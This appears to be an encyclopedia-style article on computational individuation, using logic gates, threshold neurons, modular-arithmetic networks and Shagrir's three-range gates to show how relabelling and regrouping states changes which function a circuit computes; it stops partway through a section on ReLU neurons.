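# Whether semantic content is needed to fix which function a neural circuit computes

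## Circuits, functions and content

In the philosophy of computation, computational individuation is the problem of settling when two physical systems count as performing the same computation. The problem arises for logic gates, brains and artificial neural networks alike, because even a complete physical description of such a system often fits more than one mathematical function. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes one of those functions the one the system computes. Some appeal to semantic content, meaning what the system's states represent, such as pressure on a fingertip, a price or a word. Others think that the mathematics is enough, or that wiring and use can determine the function without appeal to representation.

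The difficulty arises even in an electronic gate with two input wires and one output wire. Someone with a voltmeter could record everything it does in a four-line table.

| Input wire 1 | Input wire 2 | Output wire |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 V | 4–5 V | 4–5 V |
| 4–5 V | 0–1 V | 0–1 V |
| 0–1 V | 4–5 V | 0–1 V |
| 0–1 V | 0–1 V | 0–1 V |

The table lists voltages, with no 0s or 1s and no "true" or "false". Most people who have met logic gates will say the gate computes AND, the function whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. That answer assumes that a high voltage stands for 1, which the table doesn't specify. If a low voltage stands for 1 instead, the same four lines describe OR, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

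### From voltages to a function

Three things connect a physical gate to the label "AND". The first is the gate's physical behaviour, P, which maps each pair of input voltages to the resulting output voltage. We can determine P by measurement.

The second is a grouping, the rule that sorts physical states into types. Wires at 4.2 and 4.7 volts are in different physical states, but the table puts both in one row. A physical state sorted this way is a vehicle, which can carry a value but does not have one yet. The third is a labelling, which assigns mathematical values such as 0 and 1 to the types. The philosopher Frances Egan calls the grouping the realization function and the labelling the interpretation function. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, points out that either can vary while the physics stays the same.

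Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that philosophers had long failed to distinguish the two sources of variation. Their example is a gate with three voltage bands, 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10 volts. To get only two types, one can group the middle band with either the low band or the high one. Both groupings give a consistent table, and the tables differ even before anyone assigns 0 and 1 to the types.

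Physics does rule out some groupings. Suppose someone puts the lowest and highest bands of that gate into one type and leaves the middle band as the other. Two inputs at 7–10 volts produce 4–6 volts, while one input at 7–10 and one at 0–3 produce 7–10 volts. Inputs of the same types now lead to outputs of different types, so there is no function from types to types at all. (Papayannopoulos and colleagues mention this grouping in passing as theoretically available. It is available as a way of sorting voltages, but it does not yield a gate.)

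The whole path from mathematics to physics and back fits in one line:

f(x) = d(P(e(x)))

Here x is a mathematical input, such as the pair (1, 0). The encoding e turns x into physical states, P turns those states into a physical output, and the decoding d turns that output back into a mathematical value. If high voltage stands for 1 in the gate above, e sends (1, 0) to a high first wire and a low second wire, P gives a low output, and d reads that output as 0, the correct value for AND. Both the grouping and the labelling of voltages are specified by e and d. The encoding may pick any voltage in the right band, and the decoding must treat all voltages in a band alike. The function f therefore depends on e and d as well as on P, but the voltmeter shows only P.

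Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give the same formula for any system that changes over time. They pick any physical state from the set that encodes the abstract state, let the system run, and find the abstract state whose set contains the result. Their definition requires all physical states that start in the same set to end up in a single set, which is the condition that the bad grouping violated.

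Since e and d contribute to f, they can also perform most of the computation themselves. For example, an encoding could write every prime number with a leading 1 and every other number with a leading 0. A device that copies the first digit of its input would then "test for primality", though whoever prepared the input had already done the testing. Wolpert and Korbel observe that researchers very often forbid such hidden computation but almost never state the rule. They suggest enforcing it by limiting the time that encoding and decoding may take, for instance to some fixed power of the input's length. This limit rules out the fake primality tester but doesn't resolve the gate's ambiguity, because swapping 0 and 1 takes almost no computation.

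### Artificial neurons and trained circuits

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes some numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, the bias. With two inputs the sum is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

A further rule turns z into the neuron's output, or activation. A threshold neuron outputs 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. The more common ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs z if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. If both weights are 1 and the bias is −1.5, then z is 0.5 when both inputs are 1, −0.5 when only one is 1, and −1.5 when both are 0. The threshold neuron outputs 1 only in the first case. The ReLU neuron outputs 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the others, so calling it an AND neuron also requires counting 0.5 as "true".

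A neural network consists of many such neurons, usually in layers, with the activations of one layer serving as inputs to the next. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them in small steps that bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. A trained circuit is a part of such a network, with its learned weights, that carries out an identifiable piece of the network's work.

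The labelling problem also arises for networks, even though their activations are already numbers. They are numbers because hardware engineers long ago fixed a code that links voltages in a chip to digits. For a network, then, P is the map from activations to activations, which leaves open whether an activation of 0.5 stands for the truth value 1, a probability, or half of some quantity.

In a working system, e and d are ordinary software. In a program that sorts photographs, e converts the brightness of each pixel into a number. The network's last layer produces one score for each category, and d is a list that pairs the first score with "cat", the second with "dog" and so on. If a programmer swaps those two labels, every multiplication inside the network stays the same, but the program labels cats as dogs. In a language model, e begins with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into pieces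 and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The network's last layer gives every vocabulary entry a score, and the software selects an entry and looks up its text.

A circuit deep inside the network has no such list. It receives inputs from other neurons and sends outputs to others. Wolpert and Korbel distinguish constructed computers, whose designers choose the decoding in advance, from non-constructed ones such as brains and insect colonies, where a scientist has to infer a decoding or impose one. They admit that the distinction is not sharp, and a trained network seems to fit both categories. Engineers chose the code for the network's inputs and outputs, but a researcher studying a circuit in the middle is in much the same position as a neuroscientist recording from a brain.

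### Function and algorithm

A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is one step-by-step procedure for producing that pairing. The neuron above produces the AND pairing by adding its inputs and comparing the sum with 1.5. A different network could produce the same pairing by reversing both inputs, applying OR, and reversing the result. Someone who looked only at inputs and outputs could not tell these two procedures apart.

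Papayannopoulos and colleagues argue that looking at a system's intermediate steps cannot in general reveal which function it computes. Different functions always go with different algorithms, and a single function usually has several, so the algorithm is at least as open to doubt as the function. The intermediate steps also need to be grouped and labelled. The steps still matter to the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* reports David Chalmers's objection to Egan that a theory confined to inputs and outputs leaves out most of what computational models in logic and computer science describe.

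### What the states are about

The labels 0 and 1 are a thin kind of content. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan calls numbers, truth values and the like the mathematical contents of a system's states. One of her examples is the motor system that guides a hand towards an object in view, which she says subtracts one vector from another. The vectors and their difference are the mathematical content. The positions of the hand and the object would be specific content, which is what the states represent in the world. The same mathematical content can occur with different specific content, since the same adding circuit could total prices in one machine and votes in another.

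Both sides usually allow mathematical content in the description of a computation. They disagree about whether more specific content helps determine which computation it is. "Represent" need not imply a mind here. According to Dewhurst, a critic of the idea that computation requires representation, Mark Sprevak requires only a basic relation of aboutness between an entity and a content, and wants to avoid any reference to thinking agents.

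A second distinction is whether the facts that determine the function are narrow or wide. Narrow facts concern only the system itself, such as its wiring and table of voltages. Wide facts include its surroundings, use or history. The standard illustration is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is chemically different. A person here and a perfect duplicate there match in every narrow respect, but Putnam argues that their word "water" refers to different substances.

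The terms "wide" and "semantic" mean different things. Some philosophers believe in narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the head. And the fact that a gate's output wire runs to a motor is a wide fact about the gate, but stating it doesn't require mentioning what anything represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes Shagrir's own position as neutral between narrow and wide content. So an argument that narrow facts leave a circuit's function open does not yet show that content is needed to fix it.

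### Three questions about one system

We can ask whether a system computes at all, which function it computes, and which algorithm it uses to do so. Writers on computation in physics have mostly worked on the first question. In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) define physical computing as the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. A user, who need not be human or conscious, encodes a problem in the system, lets the system run, and decodes the result, which must match the abstract answer to within some tolerance. They reject the idea that every physical process computes, arguing that it is either false or merely renames "physical process".

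Their account leaves the second question open because it assumes an encoding and decoding. *Novel models of computation from novel physical substrates*, a 2026 paper that restates the account, says that a system performs an abstract computation "given the representation". The same gate performs a different computation under a different representation.

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, separates the claim that representation distinguishes computers from stomachs and hurricanes from the claim that it distinguishes one kind of computation from another. Jerry Fodor, who coined the slogan "no computation without representation", accepted the first claim but rejected the second. He thought that the form of a system's symbols determines which computation the system performs, whatever the symbols mean.

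For gates and trained circuits, the semantic view is that what a system's states represent helps determine which function it computes. The main positions are those of four philosophers.

- Oron Shagrir holds that a physical system can implement several mathematical structures at once, and that the content of its states always helps determine which of them it computes.
- Mark Sprevak holds that nothing counts as a computation unless it has representational content, and that this content helps to individuate it.
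- Michael Rescorla holds that content individuates some computations, notably many of those in cognitive science, and plays no such part in others.
- Frances Egan holds that the mathematical function belongs to the theory of what a system computes, while specific content is only a gloss, an informal description that makes the theory easier to use.

### Several functions, not all of them

The starting point is the modest claim by Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, that a single system "may legitimately be described as computing several distinct mathematical functions". It is easy to confuse with the notorious and much stronger claim that nearly everything computes nearly anything.

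John Searle wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Putnam had offered a proof of something similar in 1988, which Shagrir explains using a rock. In his example, an abstract machine with two states goes A, B, A, B, A, B, A. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so it passes through seven different conditions from 12:00 to 12:06, one at each minute. If we call the first, third, fifth and seventh conditions "state a" and the others "state b", the rock goes a, b, a, b, a, b, a, and so it implements the machine. The same method works for any other finite machine without inputs or outputs. If the proof is sound, we learn nothing about a brain from being told that it implements some program.

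The usual reply is that the rock matches only a single run of the machine. Chalmers argues that in a genuine implementation, the rock would also have passed from state a to state b if conditions had been slightly different. Putnam's construction doesn't guarantee this, because he grouped the rock's physical states after the fact to fit one history.

Unlike the rock, the gate passes the test. Its grouping sorts one physical quantity into bands, someone can fix the bands before any voltage arrives, and all four rows hold whatever inputs come next. Shagrir stresses that his examples of multiple implementation meet Chalmers's conditions in this way, so tightening the notion of implementation does not eliminate them. The range of choice is also small. Of the sixteen functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, the gate computes two when the bands are fixed and all three wires use the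 same code.

Wolpert and Korbel prove that systems able to simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that runs any program supplied with its data, support infinitely many computations without a trick like Putnam's. If the encoding always supplies the same program, the system computes that program's function, and there are infinitely many programs to choose from. But changing the program changes the physical starting state, whereas relabelling the gate leaves the physical event the same. Two low inputs followed by a low output are 0 and 0 giving 0 under one labelling, and 1 and 1 giving 1 under the other.

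## How relabelling inputs and outputs changes the function

A gate has an indeterminacy of labelling if the two ways of assigning 0 and 1 to the same grouping of its voltages give different functions. Two functions are different if they give different outputs for at least one input, as AND and OR do for (0, 1).

The AND/OR example is older than the philosophical debate about it. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, trace it to Ralph Slutz, an electronic engineer who described a similar gate in about 1950. Ned Block used the example in 1995, and Mark Sprevak based an argument for the semantic view on it in 2010.

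In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) use "indeterminacy" only when a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which one it actually computes. Counting labellings can show only that several functions fit the system. Something else, such as what the states represent, might still pick out one of them.

### One neuron as AND and as OR

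In the earlier threshold neuron, with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1.5, the activations 0 and 1 correspond to the gate's voltages, and the labels are the truth values T and F.

| First input | Second input | Output | If activation 1 means T | If activation 0 means T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | T, T give T | F, F give F |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | T, F give F | F, T give T |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | F, T give F | T, F give T |
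| 0 | 0 | 0 | F, F give F | T, T give T |

The fourth column is AND and the fifth is OR. To see why, write ¬x for the swap that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If f is the function under the first labelling, the second labelling gives

f*(x, y) = ¬f(¬x, ¬y)

To find the function f* that the neuron computes under the new labels, we convert the inputs back to the old labels, apply f, and convert the result to the new labels. Each conversion is a negation, so f*(x, y) is "not f(not-x, not-y)", the dual of f. If f is AND, f* is "not (not-x and not-y)". By one of De Morgan's laws, this is equivalent to "x or y", because if x and y are not both false, at least one is true. The same steps turn OR into AND.

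We can also carry the new labels through to the weights. Let u₁ and u₂ be the swapped inputs, so that x₁ = 1 − u₁ and x₂ = 1 − u₂. The neuron's sum is then

z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 = −(u₁ + u₂ − 0.5)

The neuron outputs 1 when z is above zero, and swapping the labels turns that 1 into a 0. So the swapped output is 1 exactly when u₁ + u₂ is more than 0.5, which happens when at least one of them is 1. A standard OR neuron, with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5, uses this same condition. The bias of −1.5 therefore identifies the neuron as AND only once we have decided what its activations stand for.

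Relabelling can also change which arithmetic function a circuit computes. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, retells Shagrir's example of two gates that share a pair of input wires. With high voltage as 1, one gate computes AND and the other computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. If we read the AND and XOR outputs, in that order, as the digits of a binary number, the pair adds its inputs, so 1 and 1 give 10, which is binary for 2. Dewhurst points out that flipping the labels turns the gates into OR and XNOR, where XNOR is 1 when the inputs match. The pair then computes x + y + 1, since inputs 0 and 0 give 01 (1), 0 and 1 give 10 (2), and 1 and 1 give 11 (3).

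### Functions that survive the swap

Some functions are self-dual, meaning that swapping 0 and 1 in both the inputs and the outputs leaves the function unchanged. NOT is one, since a device that turns high voltage into low and low into high is an inverter whichever voltage stands for 1. Another is the majority function on three inputs, which outputs 1 when at least two inputs are 1. If at least two inputs are 1, then after the swap at least two are 0, so the majority is 0, and swapping the output restores the 1.

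Adding a third input makes the adding device self-dual as well. Processors usually add long numbers with a unit that takes two digits and a carry from the column to the right. Its carry output is the majority of the three inputs, and its other output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Both outputs are self-dual, so the unit adds three digits under either labelling. The two-input adder behaves like this unit with the carry input held at low voltage. Under the swapped labelling, low voltage represents 1, so the carry input contributes the extra 1 in x + y + 1.

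Fresco and colleagues cite a general result: any circuit built entirely from self-dual parts computes a self-dual function, so the full swap leaves it alone. But self-dual functions are rare. The value of a self-dual function on one input fixes its value on the opposite input, where every digit is reversed, and so only half the rows of its table are free. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ rows, and the share of functions that are self-dual is

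2^(2ⁿ⁻¹) / 2^(2ⁿ)

Swapping 0 and 1 in both inputs and outputs leaves unchanged a quarter of the functions with two inputs, a sixteenth of those with three, and one in 65,536 of those with five. Fresco and colleagues use this to reply to the suspicion that only toy systems are indeterminate. The arithmetic is right, but it treats every function as equally likely. Neither evolution nor training picks functions at random, and either could plausibly produce a circuit that takes a majority vote among its inputs, a function the swap leaves unchanged. The result does show that a circuit's size alone doesn't rule out indeterminacy.

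### Relabelling each wire separately

So far all three wires have used the same code. Fresco and colleagues require this, but real hardware often mixes codes. Many chips have a reset wire that triggers a reset when its voltage is low, while other wires on the same chip use high voltage for "on". There is even less reason to assume a single code in a neural network, because high activation may correlate with the presence of something in one neuron and with its absence in another.

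If each wire can have its own labelling, there are eight ways to label the gate, and eight functions fit it instead of two. Swapping only the output's labels turns AND into NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Swapping only the inputs' labels gives NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Swapping only the first input's labels gives "not-x and y". The 16 functions of two binary inputs fall into five classes, and relabelling can turn a function into any other in its class but not into one outside it.

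| Class | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AND type | AND, OR, NAND, NOR, "x and not-y", "not-x and y", "x or not-y", "not-x or y" | 8 |
| Exclusive type | XOR, XNOR | 2 |
| First input only | x, not-x | 2 |
| Second input only | y, not-y | 2 |
| Constants | always 0, always 1 | 2 |

Relabelling cannot turn AND into XOR. Relabelling an input rearranges the four rows of the truth table without changing how many of them end in 1. Relabelling the output turns a table with k ones in its output column into a table with 4 − k. AND has a single 1, so its relabelled versions have one or three, while XOR has two. The function x also has two, but relabelling cannot turn it into XOR either, because XOR depends on both wires and relabelling cannot make the output depend on a wire that has no effect on it.

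AND and XOR also differ in whether a single threshold neuron can compute them. One neuron can compute every function in the table except XOR and XNOR. To compute XOR, it would need b ≤ 0 to stay off when both inputs are 0, and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 to stay off when both are 1, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. But turning on for either input alone requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. A researcher who finds a circuit of the exclusive type can therefore tell, without settling any labels, that it needs more than one threshold neuron.

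### A network that multiplies and adds

In a trained network the labels are often numbers or words, and relabelling can then turn one familiar operation into another. For example, a network can learn to multiply modulo 5, which means multiplying two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 5. Each of the two numbers is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and is usually supplied as a one-hot code. This code uses four input units per number, one for each possible value. The unit for the chosen value is set to 1 and the other three to 0. The network also has four output units, and the one with the highest score gives the answer.

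Relabelling the units changes 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and 4 to 2, and leaves 3 as 3, on both inputs and on the output. Each entry in the table below shows the old label and then the new one.

| | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 → 0** | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 3 → 3 |
| **2 → 1** | 2 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 0 |
| **4 → 2** | 4 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| **3 → 3** | 3 → 3 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 2 |

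The circuit computes multiplication modulo 5 under the old labels and addition modulo 4 under the new ones, where "modulo" means that only the remainder after division counts. For example, if the inputs have the old labels 3 and 4, their product is 12, which leaves 2 when divided by 5. The new labels of the same inputs are 3 and 2, and their sum is 5, which leaves 1 when divided by 4. The output unit now labelled 1 is the one previously labelled 2.

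The relabelling works because each new label is the exponent of a power of 2. Modulo 5, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, and the exponents return to 0 after 3 because 2⁴ is 16, which equals 1 modulo 5.

Relabelling the inputs and outputs changes none of the network's weights. A one-hot code gives each number its own unit and doesn't encode which number is larger or which numbers are neighbours. Suppose one team trains a network to multiply modulo 5 and another trains one to add modulo 4, with the second team assigning 0, 1, 3 and 2 to the units that the first team calls 1, 2, 3 and 4. If both teams start from the same weights and present corresponding examples in the same order, every training step is identical and they finish with the same network. A record of the activations and weights during training would therefore not help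 decide between the two descriptions.

The same construction works for any prime number. Modulo 113, the powers of 3 run through all the numbers from 1 to 112 before they repeat. If we replace each number by its exponent, a network for multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 113 becomes, with its weights unchanged, a network for addition modulo 112. For instance, 112 is 3⁵⁶ modulo 113, so its new label is 56. Multiplying 112 by itself gives 1 modulo 113, and adding 56 to itself gives 0 modulo 112, which is the new label of 1.

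Relabelling cannot turn every four-by-four table into every other. For example, no relabelling turns multiplication modulo 8 on the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 into addition modulo 4. Each of the four odd numbers gives 1 when multiplied by itself (3 × 3 is 9, 5 × 5 is 25 and 7 × 7 is 49), whereas adding a number to itself modulo 4 gives 0 for some numbers and 2 for others. Relabelling each input and the output separately does not make the tables match either.

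Most relabellings produce functions we have no name for. If the inputs and outputs share one code, we can assign the labels 0 to 3 to the four units in 24 ways, which yield 12 different tables. One of these is addition modulo 4, and the other 11 are unfamiliar. One could rule out those 11 because they are unfamiliar, but this gives no reason to prefer multiplication modulo 5 to addition modulo 4, since both are familiar.

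### The same sum with different frequencies

Relabelling can also leave the function alone and change the description of the algorithm. The best-known case for studying this is addition modulo 113. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that had learned this task. They found that it worked with angles. Roughly, the network places each number x on a circle, at kx/113 of a full turn from the start, for a few whole numbers k that researchers call frequencies. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with the rule

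cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Adding angles this way amounts to adding numbers modulo 113, because a full turn brings the sum back to the start. The output score is highest for the number whose angles match the sum.

Suppose an analysis finds the frequencies 14 and 42 in such a network, and a researcher then relabels every number x as 14x modulo 113, so that 1 becomes 14, 2 becomes 28, and 10 becomes 27. With the same weights, the network still adds modulo 113 under the new labels, because 14a + 14b = 14(a + b). But the researcher would now report frequencies 1 and 3. The angle that was 14x/113 of a turn is now the new label divided by 113, which is frequency 1, and the angle that was 42x/113 of a turn is three times that, which is frequency 3.

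There are 112 relabellings of this kind, one for each non-zero multiplier, and they can turn any single non-zero frequency into any other non-zero frequency. So it would be a mistake to look in the weights for a reason why a network uses a "high" frequency such as 42 instead of a "low" one such as 3. No multiplier changes the number of frequencies or the relation between them, so the second is still three times the first after the relabelling.

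This case differs from the AND gate. Someone who insists that the network computes addition modulo 113, perhaps because its makers wanted it to, must also say which unit stands for 1 to determine which frequencies it uses.

### Adding logarithms

A similar ambiguity arises when activations vary smoothly. Fresco and colleagues describe a box with two inputs and one output, each a continuous quantity such as a voltage. The output is the sum of the inputs, so the box appears to add, but it multiplies if the values are logarithms. With logarithms to base 10, inputs of 2 and 3 stand for 100 and 1,000, and the output of 5 stands for 100,000. Slide rules work the same way, with the user adding two lengths and reading off a product.

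Fresco and colleagues argue that saying the box really only adds, because 1 volt and 2 volts make 3 volts, confuses an accumulation of voltage with the addition of numbers. Their argument is sound as far as it goes. Taking 3 volts to stand for the number 3 is itself a labelling, though one so natural that it is easy to overlook.

The same goes for an artificial neuron's sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. If x₁ and x₂ are the natural logarithms of X₁ and X₂, the sum is the logarithm of

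e^b · X₁^w₁ · X₂^w₂

If a neuron's inputs and output are read as logarithms of quantities, its weights act as powers and its bias as a constant multiplier. A ReLU neuron, which turns negative sums into zero, then replaces any product below 1 with 1. This reading is natural for the scores that a language model gives to vocabulary entries, because the model raises e to the power of each score after the last layer to get quantities proportional to probabilities. When a circuit adds an amount x to a score, it therefore multiplies the corresponding quantity by e^x.

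Logarithms are one of infinitely many options. If each value stands for the square of a length, the box computes the longest side of a right-angled triangle from the other two. For example, lengths of 3 and 4 enter as 9 and 16, and the output of 25 stands for 5. But the box can't compute the larger of two numbers under any labelling, because the larger of x and x is x, whereas adding a value to itself changes it unless the value is zero.

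Fresco and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the LGMD, a locust neuron that responds to objects on a collision course. Its firing rate peaks when an approaching object reaches a certain angular size on the locust's retina, and this peak typically triggers an escape. They hold that the main body of the cell adds under one description and multiplies, by adding logarithms, under another. They say that anything that settles whether the box's inputs and outputs are logarithms must lie outside the box. For the neuron, that could be its wiring to neighbouring cells, so the example doesn't yet show that semantic content is needed.

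### Is the computation what all the labellings share?

One response is to deny that we have to choose between AND and OR. Two functions are isomorphic if a one-to-one relabelling turns one into the other, as swapping 0 and 1 in every input and output turns AND into OR. Perhaps the computation is what isomorphic functions have in common, and asking whether it is AND or OR is like asking whether a distance is really in miles or in kilometres. Shagrir lists several philosophers who deny that labelling is part of a computational theory at all, including Colin Klein, who published "Computational Individuation: Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy" in the journal *Analysis*.

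In *The Determinacy of Computation*, Curtis-Trudel (2022) identifies a tension behind the debate. Computational explanation seems to need a single description of a system at a time, but a system that fits one computational description seems to fit many. The proposal that these descriptions are only notational variants of one another would remove the tension, because the system would then have just one description and we would not need content to select it.

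Dewhurst defends a related view. He accepts that whether a gate computes AND or OR is open until someone assigns content, and concludes that we should individuate computations without distinguishing AND from OR. He compares the gate with its mirror image, whose output is high unless both inputs are low. Either gate can serve as an AND gate in some system. But if both are in the same system, an engineer can tell them apart by their voltages alone, and Dewhurst thinks computing doesn't require us to individuate them any further.

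His version relies on physical details, and he acknowledges that no two machines are physically identical, so perhaps no two ever perform the same computation. Fresco and colleagues give the example of an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one, which on his version would count as computing different functions. Isomorphism avoids this problem because it depends only on the pattern of the types, not on what they are made of.

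The isomorphism test has to apply to whole circuits, though. Taken individually, the gate and its mirror image have the same isomorphism class, {AND, OR}, but replacing one with the other inside a working machine will usually make the machine fail. A defender of isomorphism can deal with this by relabelling every wire at once and checking whether the two complete machines match.

Deciding which relabellings should count as preserving the computation is harder. If all wires must share a code, AND and OR are one computation, while NAND and NOR are another. If each wire may have its own code, all four are the same. This is awkward because NAND gates alone can produce every Boolean function, whereas AND gates alone can't produce NOT. But the first rule forbids mixing codes, which ordinary chips do.

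Fresco and colleagues object that saying a neural structure computes "AND or OR" is less informative than either answer alone, although it still predicts the structure's behaviour. They think it would end the empirical investigation too early. This objection seems weak for the modular networks. Multiplication modulo 5 and addition modulo 4 share a pattern that mathematicians call the cyclic group of order four and know a great deal about. A researcher who describes the network in those terms loses no information about how it works and won't waste time explaining frequencies that depend on the labels. The objection is stronger when we ask why a circuit is useful where it is. An animal or a robot may need a signal when either of two things happens, and the description "AND or OR" doesn't tell us whether the circuit provides it.

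Shagrir also uses the example of a robot arm to argue against Egan. If a computational theory doesn't distinguish AND from OR, he argues, then mathematical content isn't part of the theory and is a gloss, like specific content. He adds that dropping the labels does nothing to settle the choice of grouping, including where the thresholds lie.

### Can structure tell 0 from 1?

A more radical objection is that a theory without labels can't even have two digits. Doherty (2021) raises it in *Computational Individuation* against what she calls pure structuralism, the view that a system's causal structure alone determines its computation. She uses "digit" to mean a type of physical state considered only for its role in the computation, so 0 and 1 are just positions in a pattern.

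She first argues that structure can't determine which digit is which. If it did, it would also determine whether the gate was AND or OR, and structuralists admit that it doesn't. She then argues that the two digits have exactly the same structural role. If 0 and 1 are swapped throughout a system with NOT, AND and OR, then by De Morgan's laws AND and OR change places, while NOT and the overall pattern stay the same. Structuralists can distinguish the digits only by structure, so on their view 0 and 1 must be the same digit, and binary computation is impossible.

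Critics of structuralism in mathematics have used the same form of argument. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i. Replacing i with −i in every complex number turns a + bi into a − bi and preserves all sums and products. Structuralists think that numbers are only positions in a structure. Since i and −i occupy matching positions, structuralism seems to imply that they are the same number, but they are different numbers.

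The argument works less well for a single gate than Doherty suggests. In the original example, one low input is enough to make the output low, but one high input isn't enough to make it high. We can state this structural difference between the two types without mentioning 0, 1 or truth. Swapping the types gives the mirror-image table, with three high outputs instead of three low ones. The swap leaves a table unchanged only when the function is self-dual, as with NOT or majority. So for a single device, if swapping the labels on all inputs and outputs changes the function, the device's structure distinguishes the types. Doherty's conclusion needs a system that contains AND and OR in matching roles, so that the gates can change places along with the digits.

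In *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, Doherty and Dewhurst (2022) offer an answer to Doherty's own earlier objection for systems like that. They reject the principle that things with all the same properties must be one thing. They follow the mathematician David Hilbert, who held early in his career that a consistent set of axioms is enough for the structure it describes to exist. On this view, −1 has two square roots because the statement that it does is consistent with the rest of arithmetic, even though nothing in the structure marks one of them as i. They compare the roots to the left and right halves of an isosceles triangle, which are distinct even though they match perfectly.

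In the same way, they argue, binary computation requires two digits but no fact about which is 0. If a model requires an AND gate and an OR gate, either component can fill either place as long as the two fit together correctly. On this account, a gate can implement AND or OR, but not both at once.

This avoids the absurd conclusion that 0 equals 1, but it requires a broad notion of implementation, in which any physical structure that fits a model implements it. Doherty and Dewhurst accept that some further restriction may be needed to stop nearly everything from counting as computing. They also accept that any assignment of truth values to a gate like the one above is arbitrary, but they consider this harmless because the component does the same thing whatever we call its states.

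## How moving the thresholds changes the function

Two reasonable choices of where a gate's low state ends and its high state begins can produce different functions. People who debate labels take this boundary for granted and ask only which state is 1. A system has an indeterminacy of grouping if at least two ways of sorting the same physical states into types, such as low and high, each give a consistent table, and the tables differ.

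Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this functional indeterminacy, and they call the ambiguity of labels interpretative indeterminacy. A system can have either without the other. For example, an ordinary electronic gate with two well-separated voltage bands may have only interpretative indeterminacy. On their account, the argument that a rock runs every program relies on unconstrained grouping, while tricks like the fake primality tester rely on unconstrained labelling.

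### Shagrir's three-range gates

Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) starts with the pair of gates that adds two binary digits: gate A computes AND and gate B computes XOR. Shagrir then supposes that both gates turn out to distinguish three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) and high (over 5 volts). Gate A's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Gate B's output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

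| Input 1 | Input 2 | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low |
| low | middle | middle | middle |
| low | high | middle | high |
| middle | low | middle | middle |
| middle | middle | middle | middle |
| middle | high | middle | high |
| high | low | middle | high |
| high | middle | middle | high |
| high | high | high | middle |

To describe these gates with only 0 and 1, we have to merge the middle range with one of its neighbours. If we cut at 5 volts, low and middle both count as 0. Gate A then outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and gate B only when exactly one is, so the pair adds. If we cut at 2.5 volts, only low counts as 0. Each gate now outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, so both gates compute OR and the pair no longer adds. High voltage counts as 1 in both descriptions. (As with the earlier three-band gate, merging low with high gives no consistent table.)

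Swapping the labels as well gives four descriptions of each gate.

| | Cut at 5 V, high is 1 | Cut at 5 V, low is 1 | Cut at 2.5 V, high is 1 | Cut at 2.5 V, low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | AND | OR | OR | AND |
| Gate B | XOR | XNOR | OR | AND |

Gate A alone is not a problem for someone who counts isomorphic functions as a single computation, because AND and OR are duals, so the gate stays in the same class wherever the threshold is set. But moving the threshold switches gate B between XOR and OR, and no relabelling turns one into the other, even one wire at a time. Gate B's function therefore isn't fixed even up to isomorphism. The same is true of the three-band gate that Papayannopoulos and colleagues use, which is XOR under one grouping of the bands and OR under the other.

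Moving the cut also changes which physical states count as alike, which swapping labels never does. A wire at 1 volt and a wire at 3 volts carry the same digit if the cut is at 5 volts and different digits if it is at 2.5, whichever range we label 1. Fresco and colleagues still treat this case in the same framework as the label swap, because "0 for low, 1 for middle or high" is one more way of labelling three ranges. They leave open whether it is a separate kind of indeterminacy. One important difference is that we can undo a swap of 0 and 1, but once we have merged middle with high, we can't tell from the digit 1 which of them was on the wire.

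### A neuron that adds its inputs

The same thing happens in a ReLU neuron with two weights of 1 and no bias. If its inputs are 0 or 1, its output is x₁ + x₂, which is 0, 1 or 2.

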